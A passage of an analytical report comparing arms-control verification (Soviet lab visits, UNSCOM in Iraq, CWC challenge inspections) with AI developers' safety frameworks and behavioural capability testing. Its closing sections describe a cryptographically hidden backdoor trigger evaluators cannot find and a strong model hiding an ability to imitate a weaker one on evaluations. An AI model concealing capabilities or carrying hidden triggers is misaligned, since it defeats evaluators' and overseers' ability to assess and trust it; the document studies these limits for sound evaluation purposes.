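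Visits like these can show that a laboratory exists, that it does roughly what its government says it does, and that its staff can explain the work. But under the French model, a review happens only if the state under review requests it, and that state decides whether to publish the report. A government with a secret site would have no reason to include it in the visit. Visitors to the declared American laboratories in 2000 would have had no reason to ask about a shed in Nevada. States with nothing to hide are also the most likely to volunteer, so the visits may mainly provide reassurance about countries that people already worried little about.

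Lentzos's focus on biodefence covers the area where the American omission occurred. Reciprocity gives a state some reason to open its laboratories, because it gets to see its neighbours' in return. Neither feature would help much with a state determined to cheat.

### What the draft text would change

Members have since negotiated modest changes. The BWC Working Group's draft of October 2025 recommends training states that struggle with the forms and encouraging them to submit partial returns until they can complete them. Members would review the forms themselves every five years, beginning at the 2027 review conference. The draft also includes a platform for sharing lessons from voluntary transparency exercises, which would presumably cover visits like the French one. The secretariat would compile factual information from the returns to help members identify trends, but under the draft,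 no one would be required to check the answers.

The choice of which changes to make to the forms is more sensitive. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) records that Russia pressed for text saying that members should consider existing proposals, including its own on overseas military laboratories. CBW Events also reported that delegates provisionally agreed the whole section on confidence-building measures on 21 August 2026, after a Peruvian facilitator found wording that balanced changes to the forms against voluntary measures. The agreement is not binding unless members adopt the entire report.

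### What AI developers declare

A system card covers a single model, while a developer's safety framework is a standing policy that sets out which capabilities the company will test for, the level at which it considers each one dangerous, and what it will do when a model reaches that level. The company writes both documents about itself, as states do with their CBM returns.

A good system card is more informative about absence than a CBM return. In its card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic stated that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold and described the tests and expert exercises behind that judgement. Readers can disagree with that reasoning, but they have no reasoning to examine when a list only implies absence by leaving something out. The card still lacked the scores at larger budgets and the independent assessment that its outside reviewers wanted. Developers also have a legitimate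 reason to withhold some details of weapons-related tests, since those details could help an attacker, and states make the same argument about biodefence.

In one respect, outsiders can contradict an AI developer more easily than they can contradict a state, because the model is publicly available and they don't have to find a hidden building. With an open-weight model, anyone can try to demonstrate the capability. With a closed model, the people best able to refute a claim about the underlying weights are employees and any evaluators the company lets in. In the calculation above, a false claim about an open-weight model is therefore much more likely to be exposed, and a long period without contradiction should be stronger evidence that the claim is true.

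Outsiders can also use a framework as a baseline for judging a company's later conduct. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, give the example of xAI, which promised in its framework to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card. A draft of the framework had included specific capability thresholds, which xAI removed from the final version. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests. Outsiders could point this out only because xAI had published the draft, though publishing it didn't stop the company from changing the document.

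Some of these declarations are no longer entirely voluntary. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk and how far third parties were involved. Developers may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger public safety. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice, which is one way to comply with the AI Act, must give the EU's AI Office their framework and a report on each covered model. The California documents are mostly for the public and the European ones mostly for the regulator, like the public and restricted versions of a CBM return.

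SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for a violation, including when a developer breaks its own framework. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what would count as breaking one. The risk of a fine also gives developers a reason to promise less, or to make their promises vague. For example, if a developer says only that it "may consider" outside testing "as appropriate", it would be hard to show that it broke its word.

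### How specific are the frameworks?

Vague promises are common. In December 2025 Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria. They took the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. They scored each criterion from 0% (the framework doesn't mention it) to 100%. Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two others reviewed the scores for consistency.

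The median company scored 18%. Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI, and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%. Much of the shortfall therefore came from companies not making commitments that others in the industry had already made.

Several of the low scores bear directly on claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Most companies defined thresholds with phrases like "meaningful uplift", without saying how much uplift is meaningful. Five of the twelve scored zero on showing that their elicitation would match what a realistic attacker could achieve. Seven scored 10% or less on accounting for ways a model's abilities could improve after the test, such as further training or better tools. A claim that a model is below the threshold is hard to contradict if the framework doesn't specify where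 the threshold is or how hard the testers had to try.

Third-party verification did badly too, with one partial exception.

| What third parties would do | Best score | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Verify that security measures are sufficient | 25% | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Verify that safeguards against misuse are sufficient | 25% | OpenAI, G42 |
| Vet the methods for testing capabilities | 25% or less | |
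| Repeat the capability tests | 50% | Anthropic |
| Audit or review the company externally | 90% | G42 |
| Report findings without interference | 0% | None |

External audits are the exception. G42, an Emirati company, promised annual audits of its compliance with its framework. Anthropic promised roughly annual reviews, but limited them to whether it had followed its procedures. An auditor could therefore confirm that Anthropic had run its tests on schedule without assessing whether the tests could have detected the capability.

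These scores warrant some caution. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. They scored only what the frameworks promise, so the score would be too low for a company with strong unpublished practices and too high for one that breaks its promises. The criteria measure only whether a commitment exists, not how good it is. Frameworks also change, and in February 2026 Anthropic replaced the version that the study scored.

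The study also leaves out companies that had published nothing to score. Six developers, including Mistral and Zhipu, had promised frameworks at the 2024 Seoul summit but not delivered them, while DeepSeek and Alibaba had made no such promise. Outsiders can infer no more about a company's models from a missing framework than they can about a state from a missing CBM return, but without a framework they have no baseline.

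None of the twelve companies committed in its framework to letting outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. Some may allow this in practice. But if a contract gives the developer control over publication, an evaluator who finds a capability the developer has declared absent may need the developer's permission to publish the finding.

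## What have on-site inspections been able to establish?

Inspectors have confirmed hidden biological weapons programmes when they already had a good idea of what to look for, but they have done much worse at showing that a suspected state had no such programme. British and American teams visited Soviet and Russian laboratories between 1991 and 1994, and left fairly sure that there had been a weapons programme but unsure whether it continued. In Iraq, UN inspectors took four years to establish that a biological weapons programme had existed, and in 2003 they still could not establish that it was gone.

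### Visits to Soviet and Russian laboratories

In late 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist at an institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. He described a network of nominally civilian laboratories, called Biopreparat, that worked on biological weapons. Since 1984 the United States had accused the Soviet Union in its annual reports of breaking the BWC, but according to *Biological Weapons Arms Control* (Leitenberg, 1996), the programme was exposed essentially because of this one defection. President George Bush and Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher confronted Mikhail Gorbachev, who denied that the programme existed but invited the two governments to visit Biopreparat's facilities.

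First, the governments had to negotiate how long the visitors could stay, what they could record, which vaccinations they needed and where each site began and ended. The Soviet authorities used the negotiating period to clean up the laboratories and prepare cover stories. David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in all the visits, later described what happened when the team arrived in January 1991.

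The team went to four institutes that Pasechnik knew well. At Obolensk, the hosts kept the visitors out of the plague laboratories and the aerosol test chambers on the pretext of quarantine. They also tried to restrict access to a chamber for explosive tests, because they knew a closer look would reveal damning evidence. At Koltsovo, technical staff admitted they were researching smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. At Pasechnik's old institute in Leningrad, officials said the test chambers were for agricultural projects and the milling machines were for grinding salt. Kelly described no similar incident at the fourth institute, in Chekhov.

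A milling machine alone proves very little, because it can also be used to mill salt. That explanation was suspicious because Pasechnik had already told the British what the institute did. The visitors were checking his account against what they saw, and each implausible cover story made him more credible. A team without a defector's account would have had much less reason to disbelieve the same explanations.

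The Soviet government demanded visits in return. In December 1991 its team toured three sites that had contributed to the old American weapons programme, along with a contractor that made vaccines for the military. The team saw derelict bunkers and weapons-filling lines from before 1969, when the United States gave up biological weapons, and claimed the Americans had a mothballed capability. Kelly thought this demand for reciprocity began to erode Western confidence in the process, because it drew attention away from Russia and let Moscow make counter-accusations. But it also kept the process going and probably helped persuade the directors of secret laboratories to let foreigners in.

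After Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992, the three governments reached a Trilateral Agreement. Russia agreed to allow visits to any non-military biological site at any time, as long as the visitors respected commercial secrets. That November, Russia held its own inquiry into the Leningrad institute, with British and American observers. The observers ended up asking the questions while the Russian investigators watched. The investigators concluded that the institute was doing nothing wrong, and the observers left deeply frustrated.

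A British minister told Parliament that British and American officials had visited four Russian facilities under the agreement, in October 1993 and January 1994. The minister declined to name the sites, citing commercial confidentiality, but Kelly later identified them as Pokrov, Berdsk, Omutninsk and Obolensk (a second visit).

Because the visitors could choose only four sites, the definition of a site was very important. Berdsk and Omutninsk shared their locations with other organisations that the visitors wanted to investigate. The governments eventually defined a site legally rather than geographically, so the visitors could not fully explore the premises next door. Russia would open those premises only if the visitors gave up other sites.

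Even so, the teams found signs of weapons-related activity at Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk since the BWC came into force in 1975. They saw large-scale production in hardened buildings, aerosol test chambers, stricter containment than the current work needed, and space for weapons-filling lines. But they found no conclusive proof. Equipment left over from an abandoned programme can look much like equipment kept in reserve for a new one, so these findings were stronger evidence about the past than about Russia's intentions in 1994.

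The visitors never got into a military biological site. In 1994 the governments discussed "rules of the road" for such visits, including a two-day limit and a requirement that both sides agree on each visit's objectives. According to Leitenberg, Russia agreed in principle in May 1995 to open its military sites that August, but had not done so a year later. The process lapsed in April 1996, when the Russian foreign minister wrote to the American secretary of state and got no reply.

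The visits confirmed what Pasechnik had said about the places the teams saw. A second defector, Kanatjan Alibekov, had been a deputy director of Biopreparat and had taken part in the early visits on the Soviet side. He confirmed that the hosts had deceived the visitors. But nobody could determine whether Russia was now complying with the treaty, and Western experts disagreed about whether its programme was operating, dormant or beyond revival.

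Part of the problem was managed access, which lets the host protect legitimate secrets while giving inspectors enough to judge compliance. Kelly concluded that it works only when cooperation is high. It therefore works best with the hosts that inspectors have least reason to worry about. Inspectors may accept being kept out of one room if the host makes a real effort to explain what is in it, but they will reasonably suspect the worst if the host has already lied about other rooms.

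### Pfizer, Evans Medical and trade secrets

Because the visits were reciprocal, Russian officials also went to Western drug companies. In February 1994 they visited Pfizer sites in Vigo, Indiana, and Groton, Connecticut, as well as a government animal-disease laboratory. The Vigo plant had been equipped to grow anthrax during the Second World War, and the Russians found it in ruins. Pfizer was worried about its commercial secrets at both sites and refused to allow the visits until Vice President Al Gore personally intervened.

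Kelly thought the visits were uncomfortable but probably did not compromise Pfizer's commercial interests. They still alarmed the whole American drug industry, and he thought the industry's hostile reaction contributed to the US rejection of the BWC protocol in 2001.

A month after the Pfizer visits, Russian officials went to Evans Medical in Liverpool, which they suspected of making anthrax. The company had packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops during the Gulf War. With help from government advisers, Evans handled the Russians' requests comfortably and, in Kelly's judgement, demonstrated that the site had never done anything the BWC prohibits. This is a rare example of an inspection that gave good evidence of absence. But it concerned one site and a specific suspicion, the host cooperated, and visitors could check the innocent explanation. Showing that an entire country has no weapons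 programme is much harder.

The 1994 visits were a harder test than the British and Dutch-Canadian trial inspections during the VEREX study, because the inspectors came from a country that had reason to be interested in anything they saw.

Britain also held trial inspections at its own government sites, mainly to work out how to protect military and intelligence secrets. Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, reports the lessons that John Walker of the British Foreign Office drew from them. Walker thought that even the most sensitive building could allow some form of access if the host prepared it carefully. He also thought that hosts should be open wherever they had no specific security concern, because this gave them credibility when they did need to withhold something. But inspectors became suspicious of hosts who seemed too helpful.

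These cases suggest that a well-prepared company can get through a short visit without giving away much. Companies could reply that the cases don't rule out a loss, since a competitor might use a stolen process years later without anyone tracing it to the visit, and Kelly was judging Pfizer's interests as a government official. There are also too few cases to predict how often secrets would leak under a permanent system of inspections, which is what the drug companies feared.

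### Two opposite errors in Iraq

After the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles, and created a commission, UNSCOM, to carry out inspections. UNSCOM's inspectors had far more power than the visitors to Russia. They could go anywhere, demand documents and interview staff. Iraq admitted to some military biological research but denied making any biological weapons.

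In 1991 the inspectors visited Al Hakam, a large desert plant that had been Iraq's main factory for anthrax and botulinum toxin. Iraq presented it as a civilian factory, and it later produced animal feed. Some inspectors were suspicious, but they could not prove what the plant had been for, and it stayed open for years.

UNSCOM's breakthrough came from foreign suppliers' records, which showed that Iraq had imported tens of tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient material in which laboratories grow bacteria. Iraqi hospitals could have used only a tiny fraction of it, and Iraq could not explain where the rest had gone. In July 1995 Iraq admitted producing biological agents in bulk, but still denied putting them into weapons. The next month Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then admitted filling bombs and missile warheads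 with them, and handed over many documents that it said it had found on Kamel's chicken farm. Inspectors supervised the demolition of Al Hakam in 1996.

Iraq made its first admission before Kamel left, although the case is often told as another success for defectors. The import records were so useful because the suppliers had their own copies, which Iraq could not alter. Inspectors inside Al Hakam had to judge Iraq's explanation of the equipment, whereas Iraq had to account for the missing growth medium.

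Inspectors then made much the same calculation for the weapons themselves. Iraq had declared about 8,500 litres of anthrax and said that it had secretly destroyed all of it in 1991. It had done this without inspectors present and could provide no convincing evidence of how much it had destroyed. Let $P$ be the amount that Iraq produced, $D$ the amount that it destroyed and $D_v$ the part of that destruction that inspectors could verify. If we ignore use and decay, the amount "unaccounted for" is

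$$P - D_v = (P - D) + (D - D_v)$$

The amount unaccounted for included both what Iraq still had and what it had destroyed but could not prove it had destroyed. If Iraq had destroyed everything, that amount could still be close to 8,500 litres, and more searching would not reduce it unless somebody found good evidence of the destruction.

UN inspectors left Iraq in 1998 and returned in November 2002 under a new commission, led by Hans Blix. They found no stocks of biological weapons. Blix told the Security Council of strong indications that Iraq had made more anthrax than it declared and had kept some of it, but he also warned against assuming that unaccounted-for weapons existed. The American and British governments nevertheless treated the gaps in Iraq's accounts as evidence of concealment, and invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched for weapons during the occupation,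 also found no biological stocks. It judged in 2004 that Iraq had probably destroyed its stockpile in 1991 and 1992.

Suspicion was reasonable because Iraq had lied to inspectors for years. But the missing records were weak evidence of hidden stocks, because Iraq would have lacked those records whether it had secretly destroyed its weapons or kept some. Inspectors needed evidence that was more likely in one case than the other, such as a witness to the destruction or a stock of anthrax.

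Neither stricter nor more lenient inspectors would have avoided both errors. Treating every gap as concealment would have led them to condemn Al Hakam sooner but also to be wrong about the stocks in 2003, while accepting any plausible explanation would have made them right about the stocks but wrong about Al Hakam. Reducing both errors required better evidence. Iraq destroyed much of that evidence when it got rid of its weapons in secret, and it took an invasion to establish that the stocks were gone.

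### How a challenge inspection works

UNSCOM's powers came from Iraq's defeat in a war, but the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) gives states the right to demand inspections of one another in peacetime, including at places the other state has never declared. The CWC's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* sets out this right, and its *Part X Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* gives the detailed timetable. The inspectors come from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

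1. *Request.* A member names the country it suspects, the point of entry, the type and size of the site, and the reasons for its concern. It can reveal the exact location later. The request goes to the OPCW's Director-General and its Executive Council, on which 41 members sit.
2. *Filter.* The Council has 12 hours in which to stop the inspection, if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. This takes three-quarters of all its members, and neither of the two states in the dispute may take part in the decision.
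3. *Notice.* The Director-General tells the host the location of the site at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive in the country.
4. *Perimeter.* The host can accept the boundary that the accuser has drawn around the site or propose a different one. If the host and the inspectors still disagree 72 hours after reaching the site, the host's version becomes final. Inspectors at the boundary can watch the exits and take samples of air, soil and effluent.
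5. *Managed access.* The host must provide access within 108 hours of the team's arrival in the country, but negotiates with the inspectors over how much they see in each place. The inspection lasts at most 84 hours unless the host agrees to extend it.
6. *Report.* The inspectors report what they found, and how much access and cooperation they received. The Executive Council then considers whether the host broke the treaty and whether the accuser abused its right.

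At an undeclared site, a host that uses every deadline can keep inspectors outside for five days after learning where they want to go (12 hours before they arrive and 108 hours after). It may be able to remove evidence in that time. Inspectors can check trucks leaving the site, but not people or their personal cars. In one trial at a chemical plant, dozens of vehicles left at the end of a shift, and the inspectors had to concentrate on tankers and large trucks carrying drums. These checks might catch someone moving a chemical stockpile, but they would be much less useful against someone carrying a vial of bacteria home in a pocket. This is one reason the CWC's procedure would be weaker if applied to biology.

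A host that wants to frustrate inspectors within the rules can also propose a larger perimeter than the one requested, so that they have more buildings to search in the same 84 hours. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, expected Syria to propose a much narrower perimeter, but the treaty requires the host's alternative to include the whole requested area.

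### What managed access hides

Under the CWC's rules for managed access, the host can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and, in exceptional cases, let only one inspector into part of a site. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the hidden item is unrelated to the alleged violation. For example, it may lift part of a cover or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway.

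The host can also ask inspectors to choose a few rooms at random. In 2002, 28 experts from eight countries worked through a fictional inspection in which the host opened five of the fifteen rooms in a research laboratory. If the evidence was in only one room, a random choice of five would miss it two times in three. If it was spread over three rooms, the inspectors would miss it about a quarter of the time:

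$$\frac{\binom{12}{5}}{\binom{15}{5}} = \frac{792}{3003} \approx 0.26$$

Some of the experts thought this was the wrong place for random selection. It works best for a row of similar storage bunkers, where a violation would probably involve several of them. In a laboratory where each room has a different purpose, they preferred to let the inspectors walk through with all the doors open and then choose five rooms.

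Chemical analysis has similar limits. The OPCW's instruments ran software that hid part of each result to protect commercial secrets. At its most restrictive setting, the software showed only whether a sample contained one of the chemicals on the treaty's strictest list. According to Tucker, the analyst could not tell how well the sample matched the reference or whether the machine was working properly. The software also could not report new chemical weapons that were not on the lists. Inspectors had time to collect and analyse only about five to seven samples on site.

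An inspection that finds nothing under these conditions is therefore weak evidence that there was nothing to find. The experts doubted that inspectors would ever catch a violator with weapons on site, because a government with filled munitions there would rather refuse entry and accept the political consequences. At most, they expected inspectors to find a hint of a violation, a "whiff of cordite". The inspectors' assessment of the host's cooperation is thus an important part of their report. An unexplained refusal doesn't prove that a state has weapons, but a compliant state has more reason than a violator to find a way to satisfy the inspectors.

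### Red lights and green lights

States negotiating the BWC protocol in the 1990s disagreed about how to filter requests for investigations. The CWC has a "red light" filter, under which an inspection goes ahead unless enough states vote to stop it. A "green light" filter would require enough states to vote for an inspection before it could start. American drug companies wanted a green light because they feared that other countries would use unfounded accusations to get into their plants.

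The difference between a red light and a green light matters most when states are divided or reluctant to take sides. Under the CWC, 31 of the Council's 41 members must vote to stop an inspection, so it goes ahead if as few as 11 decline to do so. A green light that required a simple majority of all members would need 21 votes in favour. Abstentions and absences therefore help the accuser under a red light and the accused under a green light. The experts in 2002 noted that many Council representatives were based in Brussels and might struggle to reach The Hague and get instructions from their governments within 12 hours. That delay would not stop an inspection under the CWC's rules, but it would block one under a green light.

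Syria illustrates the difference between red-light and green-light rules. Greengarden counted at least twelve states that had condemned Syria's use of chemical weapons and supported the American-led airstrikes in April 2018, and inferred that the Council would probably not have blocked an inspection. Twelve supporters on the Council would be enough to prevent it from blocking an inspection under a red-light rule, but nine short of the simple majority needed to approve one under a green-light rule. Other states might have supported an inspection without supporting airstrikes, so approval was still possible, but the accuser would have had to win them over.

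A green light protects against harassment, which matters more in biology because so many legitimate sites have equipment that someone could call suspicious. But it lets a violator's allies shield the violator by doing nothing. To deal with abuse, the CWC instead lets the Council consider after an inspection whether the accuser should pay some of the costs. That seems better if the main worry is occasional frivolous requests, but it would not satisfy a company that expects to lose a trade secret, because the secret would already be out.

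### Why has no state requested a challenge inspection?

So far, the problem with challenge inspections has been too few requests. No CWC member had requested one when Greengarden wrote in 2020, and no request has become public since. By contrast, the OPCW carried out some 6,600 routine inspections of declared sites in the treaty's first twenty years.

Deterrence is not the main reason that states have not used the right to inspect undeclared sites. The right may have deterred some states, and outsiders would have trouble detecting that. But if deterrence were the main reason, states would have had few serious suspicions, and they have had many. By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the treaty, and Cuba had accused the United States of doing so at Guantánamo Bay. Syria went on using chemical weapons after joining the CWC in 2013, so the right to inspect its undeclared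 sites did not deter it.

Fear of retaliation is a more plausible explanation. A state that demands an inspection may soon have to accept one, and the United States has many secret sites and a large chemical industry. The Soviet Union's demand for return visits in 1991 was an early example, but the Americans and British accepted them in exchange for access to Soviet laboratories. Fear of retaliation also doesn't explain why states with little to hide have never requested an inspection, although they may lack the intelligence to justify one.

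The accuser also has to consider that if inspectors find nothing, the accused state will claim it has been cleared, and the accuser will look dishonest or badly informed. To improve the chances of success, the accuser has to give the inspectors precise information, which may expose a spy or a method of surveillance. It may also come under pressure to talk to the suspect first. China, Iran and Russia have argued that a state must exhaust consultations before it requests an inspection. The European Union disagrees, and has the better reading of the treaty, which says only that states "should, whenever possible" try this first. Private consultations, even if optional, would alert a violator, who could then remove the evidence.

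The American-led airstrikes on Syria in April 2018 are consistent with this explanation. The United States fired 76 missiles at one target, the Barzah research centre near Damascus, which the OPCW had inspected twice in 2017 under a special decision of its Executive Council. The inspectors found no listed chemicals in their samples and observed no activities inconsistent with the treaty. Syria had more than five weeks' notice of the first inspection, because it postponed the visit on security grounds, and the inspectors did not see every area on that visit. Greengarden asks why a government with enough intelligence to choose a target did not use it to request an inspection. One likely answer is that a third inspection could well have found nothing, which would have made the strike harder to justify. The allies also wanted to punish Syria for a chemical attack that April, and an inspection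 would not have done that.

The risk of an embarrassing failure explains more than the alternatives do, because it applies to every accuser, including one with strong suspicions and few secrets of its own. The risk also grows with time. In 2002, Tucker recorded a worry that, after five years without an inspection, people had come to expect the first one to expose a clear violation. That expectation has presumably grown since. The experts suggested that accusers should say from the start that they want to clarify a concern rather than expose a violation, and that an inconclusive result doesn't mean the host is compliant. This is sensible, but it means an innocent host could go through the whole procedure without clearing its name.

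Money could now become another obstacle. In 2002 the OPCW had no separate budget for challenge inspections and would have had to cut back on routine inspections to pay for one. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the organisation was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid its dues. The shortfall can't explain decades of disuse, but it gives states another reason to hesitate.

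Inspectors in Syria have recently had more success without a challenge inspection. According to SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms control, Syria's declared chemical programme was thought to have been eliminated under OPCW verification by 2016. Then rebels overthrew the government of Bashar al-Assad, and the new authorities began to help the inspectors. AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that in May 2026 an OPCW team searched undeclared locations with the new authorities' backing and found dozens of chemical munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets. An opinion article in The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump should fund OPCW amid Iran chemical weapons threat*, says that another 19 questions about Syria's declaration remain open. None of this shows that the inspectors had missed anything at Barzah, since the searches were elsewhere in Syria. But it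 supports Kelly's view of cooperation, because the OPCW had been working in Syria for more than a decade and found these weapons once the government wanted them found.

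## Can tests of behaviour prove that a capability is absent?

Tests of behaviour cannot prove in general that an AI system lacks a capability. If the tests resemble a particular system's later use and nobody retrains the system, they can put an upper bound on how often it is likely to succeed at a particular kind of task, which may be enough to support a narrow claim.

### What a run of failures leaves possible

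Suppose that a model has the same probability $p$ of succeeding each time it attempts a task, and that the attempts are independent. The chance of $n$ failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper limit on the success rate:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

When testers see no successes, they can still estimate an upper limit on the system's success rate. If the rate were any higher, they would have seen at least one success more than 95% of the time. Carter and Woolson (2004) derive this limit for small medical trials in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, and warn against inferring that a treatment is harmless because a few patients had no side effects.

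If a model fails 300 times in a row, its success rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, a user who makes 500 attempts will almost certainly succeed at least once:

$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 0.993$$

The chance of any success in 500 attempts stays below 1% only if the success rate per attempt is about 1 in 50,000 or lower. Testers would need roughly 150,000 consecutive failures to establish a rate that low with 95% confidence. They could run that many trials of a short task that a computer can grade, but not of an exercise that occupies experts for two days.

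The user also has to recognise the one success among hundreds of failures. This is easy with a software exploit, which the user can test by running it, but much harder with a laboratory plan, because the only way to test it may be to carry it out. The 99.3% figure is therefore more worrying for cyberattacks than for biology.

It also matters whether the trials are independent. If testers get 300 failures by running 30 tasks ten times each, they learn a lot about those 30 tasks, but their evidence about a new task is closer to 30 failures than 300.

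Testers can learn more from each failure by measuring how close it came to a success. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each prompt would produce harmful information, even for prompts the model refused when tested. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably as they added prompts, which let them extrapolate to larger sets. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all their settings, the method underestimated the risk of the worst prompt 34% of the time. It also assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, which does not hold for an attacker who learns from failures.

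### The limit covers only what testers sampled

The $3/n$ limit applies only to attempts like those in the test, with the same tools, instructions and kind of task. However many times the bare model tested by Riegler and colleagues had failed, its failures would have been no evidence of what it could do inside its pipeline. They also cite a comparison in which one model scored from 20% to 80% on an 89-task benchmark, depending on the software around it.

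The choice of prompts makes a similar difference. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) presents a method for estimating how often a model does something rare, and its estimates depended strongly on which other model wrote the prompts.

A capability might also appear only under a condition that testers seldom create. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how many tests it takes to meet such a condition. If the condition occurs in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of test prompts, testers need about $\ln(1/\eta)/\varepsilon$ prompts to reduce the chance of missing it to $\eta$. For a condition that occurs in 1 of every 10,000 prompts, they need about 30,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of meeting it. Some users may meet it every day. Srivastava compares this to testing a self-driving car on roads with almost no snow and then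 selling it to someone in a snowy region.

A developer could even create such a condition on purpose. Srivastava proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a model could be built so that someone with a secret key can trigger behaviour that no evaluator without the key could find in any feasible number of tests. The proof is not evidence that anyone has built such a model, but a foreign state that distrusts the developer could not rule it out by testing outputs.

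### A null result in 153 people

Trials with people have the same problem and far fewer observations. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. The trial recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

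Between June and August 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory. They worked without protocols or human help on five tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which participants had used AI.

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. If the true rate without AI is 6.6%, the upper end of the interval would put the rate with AI at about 17%.

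The interval is so wide because very few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They calculated that, at the rate they actually saw in the internet group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Other results suggest that AI helped a little. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks and at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI raises success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had completed the tasks, so it deserves less weight than the planned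 comparison.

The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not make novices ten times as successful under these conditions. It can't exclude a doubling, and whether that matters depends on how many people might try. It also measured the help these novices got from the models after four hours of training. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image to the models, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. The researchers caution against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

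When a medical study reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the methods for detecting harm were, how many patients the researchers followed, and for how long. The same questions apply to a test that finds no dangerous capability.

### What can a judge tell apart?

A larger trial would narrow these intervals. But Mahran (2026) argues in *What Lies Beyond Perception* that no amount of behavioural testing can establish that a model lacks an ability if the model might be hiding it.

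Mahran describes an evaluator, which may be a person or another model, by the distinctions it can draw. The evaluator in effect sorts everything it might see into groups and responds the same way to every item in a group. Mahran calls this sorting a partition. The model under test, or examinee, also has a partition, and it has to give the same answer to any two questions it can't tell apart. One partition is at least as sharp as another if it draws every distinction the other draws.

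The theory's basic test is the *echo test*. The evaluator sends an item, and the examinee passes if it sends back anything that the evaluator can't distinguish from the original.

In Mahran's example, the items are worked solutions to a problem. Each has a final answer from 0 to 9 and reasoning that is either valid or flawed, so there are twenty possible solutions. A coarse judge reads only the final answer and can only sort the solutions into ten pairs. Adding a second judge who reads the reasoning makes a sharper evaluator that can tell all twenty apart. Four examinees take the echo test.

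| Examinee | Coarse judge (answer only) | Sharper evaluator (answer and reasoning) |
|---|---|---|
| Reads answers and reasoning, and cooperates | Passes | Passes |
| Reads both, but hides that it reads the reasoning | Passes | Fails on flawed solutions |
| Reads only the answers | Passes | Fails on flawed solutions |
| Reads only the answers, and mistakes 8 for 3 | Fails | Fails |

The coarse judge can establish that the first three examinees tell the ten answers apart, but not whether any of them reads the reasoning. The sharper judge can establish that the cooperative examinee reads the reasoning, but it can't distinguish the examinee that hides this ability from the one that lacks it, because both always reply with a valid solution that has the right final answer.

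In general, passing gives a *one-sided bound* on what the examinee can distinguish, setting a minimum but no maximum. An examinee that confuses two items the evaluator can tell apart will fail the echo test once the evaluator has tried both. If the examinee can tell apart all the items that the evaluator can, it can distinguish enough to pass any test the evaluator can grade, as long as every item has an acceptable answer.

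A strong model can use its extra sharpness to imitate a weak one. Let $P_S(x)$ be what the strong model perceives when it receives input $x$, and $P_W(x)$ what the weak model perceives. If the strong model draws every distinction that the weak one does, some function $h$ turns the first into the second. Suppose the weak model's reply is $E(P_W(x))$. The strong model can then reply with

$$E(h(P_S(x))) = E(P_W(x))$$

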